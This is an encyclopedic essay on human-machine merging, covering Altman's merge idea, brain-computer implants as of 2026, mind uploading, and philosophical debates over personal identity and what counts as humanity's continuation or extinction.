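# Personal identity and species continuity in human-machine merging

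## Forms of human-machine merging and five cases to judge

Human-machine merging is any process that makes machine parts or programs a lasting part of a human mind or body, or that transfers a human mind into a machine. A paralyzed man who moves a cursor through electrodes in his brain has merged slightly with a machine. A person whose brain was scanned and run as software would have merged completely, if that person still existed. If many people merged deeply enough with machines, humanity might continue in another form or something else might replace it, and it is hard to say which.

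"Successor" is the neutral word for whatever exists after a merging, whether or not it is human. A "posthuman" is, more narrowly, a being changed so much that it is no longer unambiguously human by present standards.

Human-machine merging was long a subject mainly for philosophers and science-fiction writers. It has become more pressing because surgeons now give patients implants that read intended movement and speech, and because the people who run AI companies say they expect a merge and sometimes say they want one.

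### From Moravec to Altman

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one of the first detailed treatments of the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that behaves as the layer does. The patient can switch back and forth between tissue and program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then cuts the tissue away and starts on the next layer down. At the end the skull is empty, and Moravec thought the program would be the patient. The book's title, however, refers to intelligent machines that people would build and teach, which he was willing to count as humanity's children even if nobody had been copied into them.

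The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected a slower change, in which tiny machines in the brain would add artificial thinking to the natural kind until most thinking was artificial. He did not regard this as optional in the long run. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay hostile to the project, quotes him as saying that people who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

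Then came Sam Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post of 2017. Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which was then still five years away. He claimed that the merge had already begun, on fairly modest evidence: phones tell people what to do, and social media feeds settle how they feel. The argument that followed was bolder. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and superhuman AI had better form one team, and a merge is probably the best case on offer. Humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. They could serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or they could work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do.)

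Altman did not say what would make a merge successful. His examples ranged from electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot. A year earlier, he had told The New Yorker about a "full-on-crazy version" in which people upload their brains to the cloud. The Nation also quotes him in 2025 as writing that "the merge happens slowly".

Altman's 2026 statements emphasize human control of AI. On May 1 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people and "not entities to replace them". In September he backed outside auditors and shared safety standards and warned against losing control of powerful systems, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) quotes him calling a handover of control to AI a "terrible idea" in a November 18 interview. Business Today's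 *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected even a gradual handover. On November 30 they published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people.

Altman's position still leaves room for merging. In an accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". He did not say what would make them grow. Better schools or software might, but so might a brain implant, and Altman co-founded a company that develops brain interfaces. The same year he told The New Yorker that he defines winning as "people crazy uplevel", a remark quoted in Truthdig's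 *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. There is now a third option besides the two from 2017, which is to keep AI's capabilities within some distance of people's and raise the limit as people's capabilities grow.

Truthdig's essay describes all this as a plan for human extinction. It argues that digitized people would belong to a different species, so the merge that Altman offers as an escape from extinction would itself be extinction. This is a strained reading of Altman, since several of the things he has called a merge leave the body unchanged, and "uplevel" need not mean "upload". But the objection doesn't depend on what Altman meant. If everyone on Earth did upload, enthusiasts would call the result survival and critics would call it the end of humanity, though the two sides could agree on every physical fact about what had happened. More engineering detail would not settle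 that disagreement, because the two sides need a test for what counts as continuing to exist.

### The technology at the end of 2026

The implants that matter most for merging are brain-computer interfaces that decode intended movement or speech. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, put its first one into Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, on January 28, 2024. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story that shares Altman's title, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement. The electrodes detect the firing of nearby neurons. Software matches the firing patterns to intended movements and turns them into commands for a computer.

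Few people have such a device. An unofficial tracker, BCI Intel, put the number at about 100 in March 2026, and no firmer total seems to exist. Neuralink accounts for much of the growth. It had 21 participants worldwide in late January, in trials open in four countries, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Seven of the operations took place at one London hospital within three months, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November the company claimed more than 30 participants, so the overall figure is probably somewhat above 100 by now. BCI Intel also counts over 200,000 people with deep brain stimulators, which send current into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease but do not turn a person's intentions into commands or words.

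The decoding implants restore output. According to Neuralink's own figures, collected by Tesla Mag, participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and one man has steered a robotic arm to feed himself. Two participants in BrainGate, a research consortium, reached up to 22 words a minute, as reported in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles, has the best long-term record. He has used a speech implant at home for two years, producing more than 183,000 sentences and nearly two million words at an average of 56 words a minute (UC Davis Health, 2026). Ordinary conversation runs at about 150. Harrell rated 92% of the sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

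In Neuralink's speech trial, engineers connected one participant's implant to Grok, the AI assistant from Musk's AI company, so that he can tell it to carry out tasks on his computer. He also telephoned his wife in a synthetic voice driven by his brain signals. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) cautions that these are prototypes, that only one person has tried them, and that Neuralink has published no detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

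In late November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the agency has allowed the implant to be tested but has not approved it. Investors are also funding longer-term goals. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the long-term mission of Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The company raised about $250 million in its first round, according to reports gathered in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

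The decoding implants record activity in a small patch of brain and pass on what they detect. Even in the Grok demonstration, no part of the man's thinking has moved into the machine. He forms an intention with his own neurons, the assistant acts on it, and he learns the outcome through his eyes and ears.

Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on a computer, is much further off. The first step is a wiring diagram. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and fills more than a million cubic millimeters. A running copy would also need information that a wiring diagram mostly leaves out, such as how strongly each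 connection acts and how it changes with use. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simplified simulation from the fly's wiring and used it to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This is real progress, but it is still far from a copy that behaves like a particular fly. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a startup, to have his brain digitized when he dies, though nobody can do this at present.

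### Being the same and being alike

English uses "the same" for two relations, likeness and numerical identity. Two new coins struck from one die are alike in that nobody can tell them apart, but they are still two coins, and a person who spends one still has the other. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing over time. A coin that has lain in a drawer for fifty years is the same coin as the shiny one that went in, though it now looks quite different.

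A thing can have many perfect likenesses, but it cannot be numerically identical with two distinct things, because if A is B and A is also C, then B is C. Suppose an uploaded copy remembers the original's childhood and has the original's sense of humor. This is evidence, perhaps overwhelming, that the copy is like the original, but it takes a further argument to show that the original person is still alive. That argument depends on what sort of thing a person is, and philosophers have two main answers.

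Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism and persists as long as that organism does. Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) is among its best-known defenses. Life processes such as metabolism and circulation keep an organism alive, and these can continue without memory or character. An animalist will therefore say that each of us was once a fetus without thoughts, and that any of us might live for years in a permanent coma. A few artificial parts pose little difficulty for this view, since a woman with a steel hip is still an animal, but an organism cannot leave its body and be transferred as data.

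On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves that persist through mental links. The idea goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, and its most influential modern treatment is Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting belief or character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may recall almost nothing of being eight, but she is strongly connected to herself at seventy-nine, who was strongly connected to herself at seventy-eight, and so on back. This definition doesn't require cells, so a machine could, at least in principle, carry a person on if it maintained the links.

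### The five cases

"Merging" is too loose a word to judge, so the judging needs fixed examples.

Case A is a person with a brain implant linked to an AI assistant. The implant reads her intentions, and the assistant acts on them and reports back. Her brain is otherwise untouched, and if a surgeon removed the implant, she would lose a tool she relied on every day. This is the only merging case that already exists in rough form.

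Case B is part-by-part replacement, in which artificial cells gradually replace brain cells while the brain keeps working. Surgeons replace 1% of the original neurons each month for 100 months, a little over eight years, so half are gone at month 50 and all of them at month 100. If they replaced 1% of the remaining original neurons each month instead, about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100) would be left after 100 months. Each artificial cell receives and sends the same signals as the cell it replaces, and the patient goes on living and working throughout. With 86 billion neurons, the rate is about 330 cells a second. Nobody knows how to do this, but the case assumes that it works.

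Case C is an upload made by scan and copy. The scan destroys the brain, since mapping tissue in this much detail currently destroys it, and a computer then runs the copy. In one version of the case, a single copy runs. In the other, two copies from the same scan run on separate machines. This is branching, in which two or more later persons continue one earlier person. If a future scanner left the original unharmed, even a single copy would raise the problem of two candidates for being the same person.

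In case D, a human brain is joined to an AI that does a growing share of the thinking until the brain dies. Unlike in case B, the AI is not a copy of anything. It has its own training and does work the brain never did. At first it might supply a forgotten name or check a sum. Decades later it does most of the pair's remembering and makes most of their decisions, and when the brain dies it continues alone. There is no agreed unit for measuring a "share of the thinking", but the case requires only the rough idea that less and less of what the pair does depends on the brain. Of the five cases, this is the closest to what Kurzweil predicted.

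Case E is an AI built from scratch and trained on human writing. It is included for comparison and is not a form of merging, since no brain is scanned or connected to a machine. Anyone who says that humanity continues in C or D has to either explain what those successors have that E lacks or accept that humanity could continue without anyone merging.

### Four different questions

People who argue about merging often use evidence about one question to answer another. Whether *this person* continues to exist is a question of numerical identity, and animalism and the psychological approach can imply opposite answers for the same upload. The question does not arise in case E, because there was no person to begin with.

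Whether *the species* continues is a separate question from whether a person survives. Each of the first four cases concerns one individual, who can upload, die or grow a second mind without affecting the other eight billion people. The question becomes serious for the species only when nearly everyone takes the same path, or when people stop having children. The human lineage, the line of ancestors and descendants joined by reproduction, could then end, and "replacement" means that it ends while something else takes its place. The species may continue even though everyone now alive will presumably die one day. If the psychological approach is right, it is also possible that every living person survives by uploading while the species ends with the death of the last human organism.

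Whether *humanity* continues is a different question from whether a person survives. The answer depends on whether "humanity" means a species, whatever descends from it, or certain abilities. A successor could have language, humor and a sense of justice but no human cells.

A verdict about survival does not settle whether the outcome is good or bad. A person could believe that nobody survives an upload and still be glad that the copies exist. Someone else could accept that the patient in case B survives all 100 months and still think her worse off for it, if she has stopped caring about her children.

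## Choosing what has to continue: a species, its descendants or its abilities

"Humanity survived" is neither true nor false until "humanity" is defined. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many other people in AI signed a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement does not specify what might go extinct. Most readers probably thought of the human species, but Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argues that some of the signatories had a much wider class of beings in mind. Two signatories could therefore disagree about whether uploading everyone would count as the extinction they had warned against.

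### Five definitions

The Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as all living human beings taken together. Nobody can mean this quite literally, since humanity is supposed to outlast the people now alive. *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns's paper in the philosophy journal The Monist, compares humanity on this definition to a forest, which outlives any of its trees but needs new ones. Humanity then lasts until the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. This species definition is simple, and it is probably the one most people would give if asked.

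Philosophers who write about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad, tend to find it too narrow to define humanity as *Homo sapiens* alone. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists assigned them to a new species, it would be odd to say that humanity had ended while they were still alive. One alternative, the descent definition, counts *Homo sapiens* together with its biological descendants.

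Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the study of existential risk, goes much further and defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar phrase by asking what would make the loss of the human species so much worse than the loss of another. She answers that humans combine intelligence with a high degree of sentience, the capacity to feel. A different creature with both could replace us without catastrophe, at least from an impartial point of view, whether it evolved, was genetically engineered or ran on a computer. Such creatures need not live on Earth, because people who had settled other planets would matter just as much. But they must originate here, since the existence of aliens elsewhere would not make our extinction less of a loss. Greaves therefore arrives at Earth-originating,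 intelligent, sentient life. Bostrom's phrase omits "sentient", so it would also cover a machine that thinks but feels nothing.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), says he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he counts them as humanity too. This moral-agent definition differs from Bostrom's in requiring that the new beings come from us. A forum post, *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, considers moral agents that do not come from us. Suppose that humans died out and that, ten million years later, crows evolved language and a conscience. The crows would count as humanity on Bostrom's definition, because they would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, but not on Ord's, because humans did not give rise to them.

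Bostrom, Greaves and Ord all want a term for whatever it would be terrible to lose. That is a sensible way to define a catastrophe but a riskier way to define humanity, because anything good enough to replace us would then count as humanity. Finneron-Burns also thinks that a definition should reflect what people value about humanity, but she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so that losing any of these would mean losing humanity.

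### Finneron-Burns's scenarios

She reaches this definition through four imaginary cases. In the first three, human bodies remain and something else is lost.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive. They can meet their physical needs and reproduce, but they cannot rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* is not extinct, yet Finneron-Burns expects most of us to ask what the point is, and she doubts that people who work on existential risk would be comforted that a few happy people had survived. She concludes that humanity is over, and points out that even Bostrom would call a small population barely surviving in misery an existential catastrophe.

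He would, but this is weak evidence about what humanity is. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that could either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The stranded couple have almost no potential left, so Bostrom can call their situation a catastrophe while holding that humanity still exists. Finneron-Burns also asks how many people it takes to make up humanity, if two are too few, and treats the lack of an answer as a mark against the species definition. But under the species definition, one person is enough. The question is harder for Finneron-Burns, whose own view requires enough people to keep a culture going.

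The Stupid Virus is a better case. It spreads around the world and destroys people's ability to reason. In a variant, people lose their intelligence by depending too heavily on technology. Either way, people are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer manage complex language, art or science. If humanity has not survived this, then it must consist at least partly in what humans can do. Many people would share the intuition that it has not survived, and this explains why they think human extinction would be worse than the extinction of some other large mammal.

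But suppose that someone immune to the virus finds a cure after twenty years, and the infected recover. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity went extinct and then came back with most of the same people in it. It seems more natural to say that humanity lost the ability to reason for twenty years and then regained it, which implies that it existed the whole time. The scenario gives a strong reason to care about more than the species' survival, but it does not show that a species that cannot reason is no longer humanity.

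In Hell on Earth, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a repressive world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived, since nobody is flourishing. This is the least convincing of the four cases. She notes that flourishing could be either part of what humanity is or what makes humanity worth having. She raises this question about the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that because humanity is valuable, we should want it to flourish and should not be content if it "grimly soldiers on". That wording favors the second reading, since humanity has to exist in order to soldier on.

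Another problem is that if the government fell, humanity would again have gone extinct and returned. Finneron-Burns could reply that only a permanent loss of flourishing counts as extinction, but then people living under the regime could not know whether humanity still existed. Greaves notes a similar difficulty with definitions of existential catastrophe that depend on how things turn out, because shortly after a totalitarian takeover nobody could be certain that it was permanent.

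In the last scenario, all human beings upload their minds to machines, or artificial intelligence becomes conscious and carries on after we are gone. The machines reason, make discoveries, produce culture and have emotions. They don't catch diseases, and they have plenty of leisure. Anyone persuaded by the Stupid Virus scenario that humanity consists of abilities should say that humanity continues even though no humans remain. Bostrom accepts this, and Ord seems to. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017) goes further and argues that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

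Finneron-Burns avoids that conclusion by including bodies in the definition of humanity. She borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may not matter to the cosmos whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Whether kinship justifies this preference is a question about value. It is rather weak support for a definition, since people can care about bodies without thinking that "humanity" means something with a body. The scenario does show that one cannot define humanity purely by its abilities and also insist that humans continue to exist.

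### Sauchelli's property H

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli first asks what sort of thing we are, leaving aside what is valuable about us. He assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" all refer to the same beings, since we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is *our* survival.

People who warn that AI might destroy us then need an account of "us" that is wide enough to include some of our descendants. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads all our successors to develop inheritable traits that make them a new species, though they still speak some of our languages, enjoy our books and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some participants in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct. The account also has to be narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI, because otherwise a machine that killed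 everyone could count as a continuation of us.

It is harder than it looks to define humanity so that it includes our descendants but excludes an AI that kills us. Bostrom's definition includes the descendants, but it also seems to include the AI, which is intelligent and originated on Earth. One could deny that software is alive, but that would also exclude uploads, which Bostrom wants to include. Ord's definition does better, since it excludes a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons at all and so is not a moral agent. But a moral agent only has to be able to respond to moral reasons, and many moral agents, such as murderers, do terrible things. An AI that understood why it shouldn't kill us, and did it anyway, might therefore count as humanity on Ord's definition.

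Sauchelli's own candidate is a property he calls H. A being has H if it is either a member of *Homo sapiens* or another kind of biological organism that is properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The proper relation involves ancestry and may also involve culture, in which case a future species would need to be able to appreciate and develop what we have made. H is in effect a careful version of the descent definition. It includes the evolved descendants and excludes every non-biological AI, friendly or hostile.

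Suppose a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, expects to survive being uploaded to a computer. A program on a computer is not a biological organism, so she will no longer have H. If she can survive losing H, so can everyone else, and every being with H could disappear without anyone ceasing to exist. If she also defines humanity by H, she has to call this the extinction of humanity, even though her own view implies that everyone would survive it. Sauchelli concludes that she must give up either her belief that she can survive without H or her definition of humanity.

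The argument assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, which a transhumanist could reject. Nearly all the children who started school in 1990 are still alive, but none is still a child, because the word "child" applies to people only during one stage of their lives. If "human" works the same way, humanity could end while each of us carries on as something else. This view is consistent, but it means that our interest in our own survival would no longer be a reason to care whether humanity, so defined, survives.

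Another transhumanist might hold that we are minds, but minds like ours can exist only in living nervous systems. She could use a modified property, H*, which also covers beings with the right kind of biological nervous system. She would not expect to survive an upload, so the conflict doesn't arise for her.

Animalists have the opposite problem. They think that each of us is an organism, so H suits them well. Sauchelli describes an "H-animalist" who holds that to be one of us is to be a living organism of *Homo sapiens* or a properly related species. He then imagines that the environment suddenly deteriorates and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material. Afterwards, only their brains, or parts of their nervous systems, are still biological, but they think, remember and talk much as before. They may later decide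 to go back to biological bodies.

The H-animalist must say that this successful conversion was our extinction. An organism persists only if enough of its internal organization continues, and here too little does. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would find this hard to believe, and he advises them to adopt some version of the psychological approach. An animalist could dispute the biology and argue that what is left is the same organism, drastically reduced. That would avoid the conclusion that we went extinct in this case, but not in one where the brain is lost too.

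On a psychological theory that makes our survival depend on chains of memory, an event that wiped everyone's memory could be the end of us even though no one had died in the medical sense. Sauchelli thinks we may then have to add mass memory loss to the usual list of existential risks. Frick describes a similar case, in which each human generation starts from scratch without knowing that the previous one existed. He says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

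### One event, three kinds of extinction

"Extinction" is also ambiguous. Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction, of which three matter here. *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. *Final extinction* happens if it also leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack something the speaker thinks they ought to have.

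If everyone uploads and the last human body dies, that is terminal extinction, because no *Homo sapiens* remain. It is not final extinction, because the uploads exist. Whether it is normative extinction depends on what one requires of a successor. Someone who requires consciousness will count it as normative extinction only if the uploads experience nothing, even if they behave like people. Someone who requires a human body, as Finneron-Burns does, will count it as normative extinction however happy the uploads are.

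Torres classifies a scenario in which an AI kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever as terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the AI is itself a successor. This sounds perverse but follows from the definitions, and it means that avoiding final extinction is little comfort.

Torres uses these terms to accuse transhumanists and longtermists (who think that influencing the far future is among our most important moral tasks) of not worrying about whether *Homo sapiens* exists. Both groups say they want to prevent human extinction, but according to Torres they care only about final and normative extinction. The accusation has some support, since Greaves writes that the evolution of our successors into a distinct species would not in itself be cause for concern. But Torres's categories describe the world after the species has gone, without distinguishing how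 it disappeared. "Terminal extinction" therefore covers both a massacre and a peaceful change over a million years, and a person can be horrified by the massacre without being worried about the change.

### Changing the definition midway

The commonest error in arguments about merging is to start with one definition of humanity and finish with another. Here is a version that favors uploading:

1. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible.
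2. Uploading would protect humanity from extinction, since software can survive disasters that would kill every human body.
3. So nearly everyone has a reason to support uploading.

When people agree to the first claim, they are probably thinking of the species. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten "the existence of the human race", and probably few of them would have been reassured to hear that the human race might include software. The second claim is true only if uploads count as humanity. It is false on the species definition, because universal uploading would end the species. It may be true on Bostrom's definition, but that is probably not the definition people have in mind when they agree to the first claim.

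In one of the field's founding texts, Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, then immediately describes it as a risk "where humankind as a whole is imperiled". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that the second description focuses on *Homo sapiens*, while the first could cover many other kinds of being. This slip did little harm in 2002, when humans were the only plausible candidates for intelligent life on Earth. It matters once people can choose to become something else, because uploading everyone might threaten humankind without threatening Earth-originating intelligent life.

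Critics of merging also shift their terms. Elon Musk wrote in 2023 that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists", and he counted himself among the humanists. Truthdig's essay objects that Musk is an extinctionist, because Neuralink is a step towards a future that posthumans will dominate. The essay reasonably insists that "humanity" should mean *Homo sapiens*, but it then applies "extinctionism" to the pursuit of a future in which our species "will be marginalized, if not entirely erased". Marginalization may well be bad, and it may lead to extinction, but a marginalized species still exists, so the essay needs to show separately that extinction would follow.

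An effective remedy is to write out the definition, substitute it for the word "humanity" wherever that word occurs, and check whether every premise still looks true.

### Verdicts on the five cases

To apply the five cases to humanity as a whole, suppose that everyone on Earth gets the implant in case A, has their brain cells replaced in case B, uploads in case C or joins with an AI in case D. In C and D, nobody has more children, and the human bodies die. In case E, people die out for an unrelated reason and leave behind the AI they trained on their writing.

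| Definition of humanity | A: implant and assistant | B: part-by-part replacement | C: scan and copy | D: AI takes over the thinking | E: AI built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Continues | Continues | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| *Homo sapiens* and its biological descendants (H) | Continues | Continues | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
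| Humans and any moral agents we give rise to (Ord) | Continues | Continues | Continues if the copies are moral agents | Continues if the AI is a moral agent | Continues if the AI is a moral agent |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Continues if people still reason for themselves | Continues | Ends | Ends, perhaps before the bodies die | Ends |

In Case B, even someone who thinks that no patient survives the procedure can say that the species does. Only the brain cells are artificial, so the bodies go on living and can have children, who start life with ordinary brains. The two biological definitions agree in all five cases because people never evolve, or engineer their children, into a new species.

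Finneron-Burns's definition needs the most care in cases A and D. An assistant that only carries out instructions doesn't harm anyone's ability to reason. But in case D people hand over more and more of their thinking, which could become the variant of the Stupid Virus in which technology takes away their intelligence. Under this definition, humanity would then end decades before the last human body died.

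In case C, none of the definitions depends on whether one or two copies of each person are running. Branching raises a problem about personal identity, but a world with two copies of everyone still has intelligent life and moral agents.

In the last three columns, none of these definitions separates the uploads in C from the AI in E, provided that both are moral agents. Under each definition, humanity either ends in both cases or continues in both. Many people who like the idea of uploading would want to say that an upload continues humanity in a way that the AI does not, and for this they need a further requirement. The obvious one is that a successor must continue particular human minds. An upload has a particular person's memories and unfinished plans, while the AI in E learned from millions of people and has none of their memories. But to rely on this requirement, supporters of uploading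 would have to show that a copy continues a mind and does not merely resemble it.

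## Testing whether the same person survives

Anyone who takes the psychological approach needs a rule to distinguish a copy that continues a mind from one that merely resembles it. Most discussions start with Locke's rule and Parfit's revision of it.

### From Locke's memory test to Parfit's chains

Locke wanted an account of personal identity that would work with or without souls. The philosopher Alex Byrne explains that Locke thought God might have made matter that can think, and he wanted the Day of Judgment to make sense either way. Locke suggested that a defendant is the person who committed the crime if she remembers committing it. This test suits uploading fairly well because it doesn't require the same body.

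Taken literally, though, Locke's rule is false. Parfit (1984) remarks that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning, so by Locke's rule someone else must have done it. His solution is an overlapping chain of psychological links, which can extend back through any number of days he has forgotten. He counts intentions, beliefs and desires as links, along with memories.

There may be one direct link between one day and the next, or several thousand. Connectedness is *strong* when the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. Continuity requires strong connectedness at every step of the chain. Parfit grants that no exact threshold is plausible, but he considers half certainly enough.

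Parfit defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness because identity is transitive. If Monday's person is the same as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is the same as Wednesday's, then Monday's is the same as Wednesday's. Strong connectedness is not transitive, since it can hold between each day and the next but fail across twenty years. Continuity is transitive, so it can serve as a test of identity. On Parfit's psychological criterion, a later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with you.

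The condition about causes distinguishes continuing a mind from resembling it. Suppose a climber falls and is knocked unconscious just after hearing his companion shout. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. His impression is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because the impression comes from the companion's story and not from the experience.

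The versions of the criterion differ in what may cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, so no upload could pass. The wide version allows any reliable cause, such as a good scanner, and the widest allows any cause at all. Parfit prefers the looser versions and compares them to artificial eyes. If a lens and a microcomputer sent the optic nerve the same signals as a natural eye, some people might refuse to call the result seeing, but it would be just as good. This comparison supports uploading less than it appears to, because people value eyesight for what it delivers, and critics of uploading deny that people value their own survival in that way.

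The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a case from Bernard Williams that shows how much depends on the cause of a person's memories. Someone erases Charlie's memories and gives him accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Judged by his body, he is still Charlie. On the narrow criterion he is probably neither man, because his links to Charlie's past are gone and his links to Fawkes have an abnormal cause. On the looser versions, he might be Fawkes if the memories came from a recording of Fawkes's brain, but not if they came from a historian's lucky guesses.

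### What repeated upgrades do

Now suppose that a woman upgrades her mind repeatedly, and that each upgrade destroys a tenth of her remaining links to her original self. If the normal number of links from one day to the next is 1,000, strong connectedness requires 500. She has 900 links to her original self after the first upgrade, 531 after the sixth and 478 after the seventh (1,000 × 0.9⁷). Neighboring stages always share 90% of their links, so continuity holds from first to last. But the woman who comes out of the seventh upgrade is no longer strongly connected to the woman who went in for the first. After 22 upgrades, fewer than a tenth of the original links are left, and after 44, fewer than a hundredth.

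The example assumes that she forms new memories and plans between upgrades. If she didn't, her total would shrink too, and at the seventh upgrade even neighboring stages would have fewer than 500 links between them.

By the psychological criterion, therefore, she survives every upgrade, and could eventually become a being that remembers nothing of her life and shares none of her desires. Ordinary aging has a similar effect, as Parfit notes when comparing himself with the man he was twenty years earlier. But people age for only a century or so, while an upgrader might continue for thousands of years.

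The timing also matters more than it should. Parfit counts links over a day, so if a clinic performed all seven upgrades in one afternoon, only 48% of the links would hold across that day. With half as the cutoff, the chain would break and the woman would cease to exist, even if a slower schedule would have left her in exactly the same state. Any cutoff produces awkward cases, as a defender can point out, but it is hard to believe that her survival depends on how the clinic schedules her upgrades. This is some reason to think that continuity is the wrong thing for her to worry about.

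Parfit thinks connectedness is the more important of the two relations. He argues in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that it cannot be irrational to care less when what matters holds to a lesser degree. He doesn't dispute that a person's distant future is her own, or that saving for it is in her self-interest, only that self-interest settles what she has reason to do. So a woman considering her first upgrade may reasonably give little weight to the pleasures of whoever emerges from the twenty-second.

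David Lewis, the other main defender of psychological links, went further and held that *connectedness* is necessary for identity. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that, on this view, a body that outlasted its connectedness would come to embody a different person. The person who upgrades repeatedly would then be an early member of a long series of overlapping people and would not live forever.

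Counting links is crude because it gives the memory of a parking space as much weight as love for a daughter. Many people also regard moral character as more central to a person than memory or skill. The count also leaves out what the person thinks of the change. A woman who has always hated her bad temper may feel more herself after an upgrade removes it, though by Parfit's count she has lost links.

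### One upload and then two

A scan destroys Ruth's brain, and Computer 1 runs the only copy. The copy has all her links and the scanner is reliable, so on the wide criterion the copy is Ruth. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) compares a single upload like this with a double upload, in which Computer 2 runs a second copy from the same scan.

Ruth cannot be both copies, since she is one person and they are two. She can hardly be just one of them, since nothing favors either. So she seems to be neither, yet each copy has everything that would have made it Ruth if the other had not existed. Parfit asks how copying her successfully twice could count as failing to preserve her.

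Treating the copies as a single person with a divided mind can have very odd consequences. Parfit considers this view for his own version of the case, in which surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body. After many years, he says, the two might meet, fail to recognize each other and play tennis. On this view, one man would be playing against himself.

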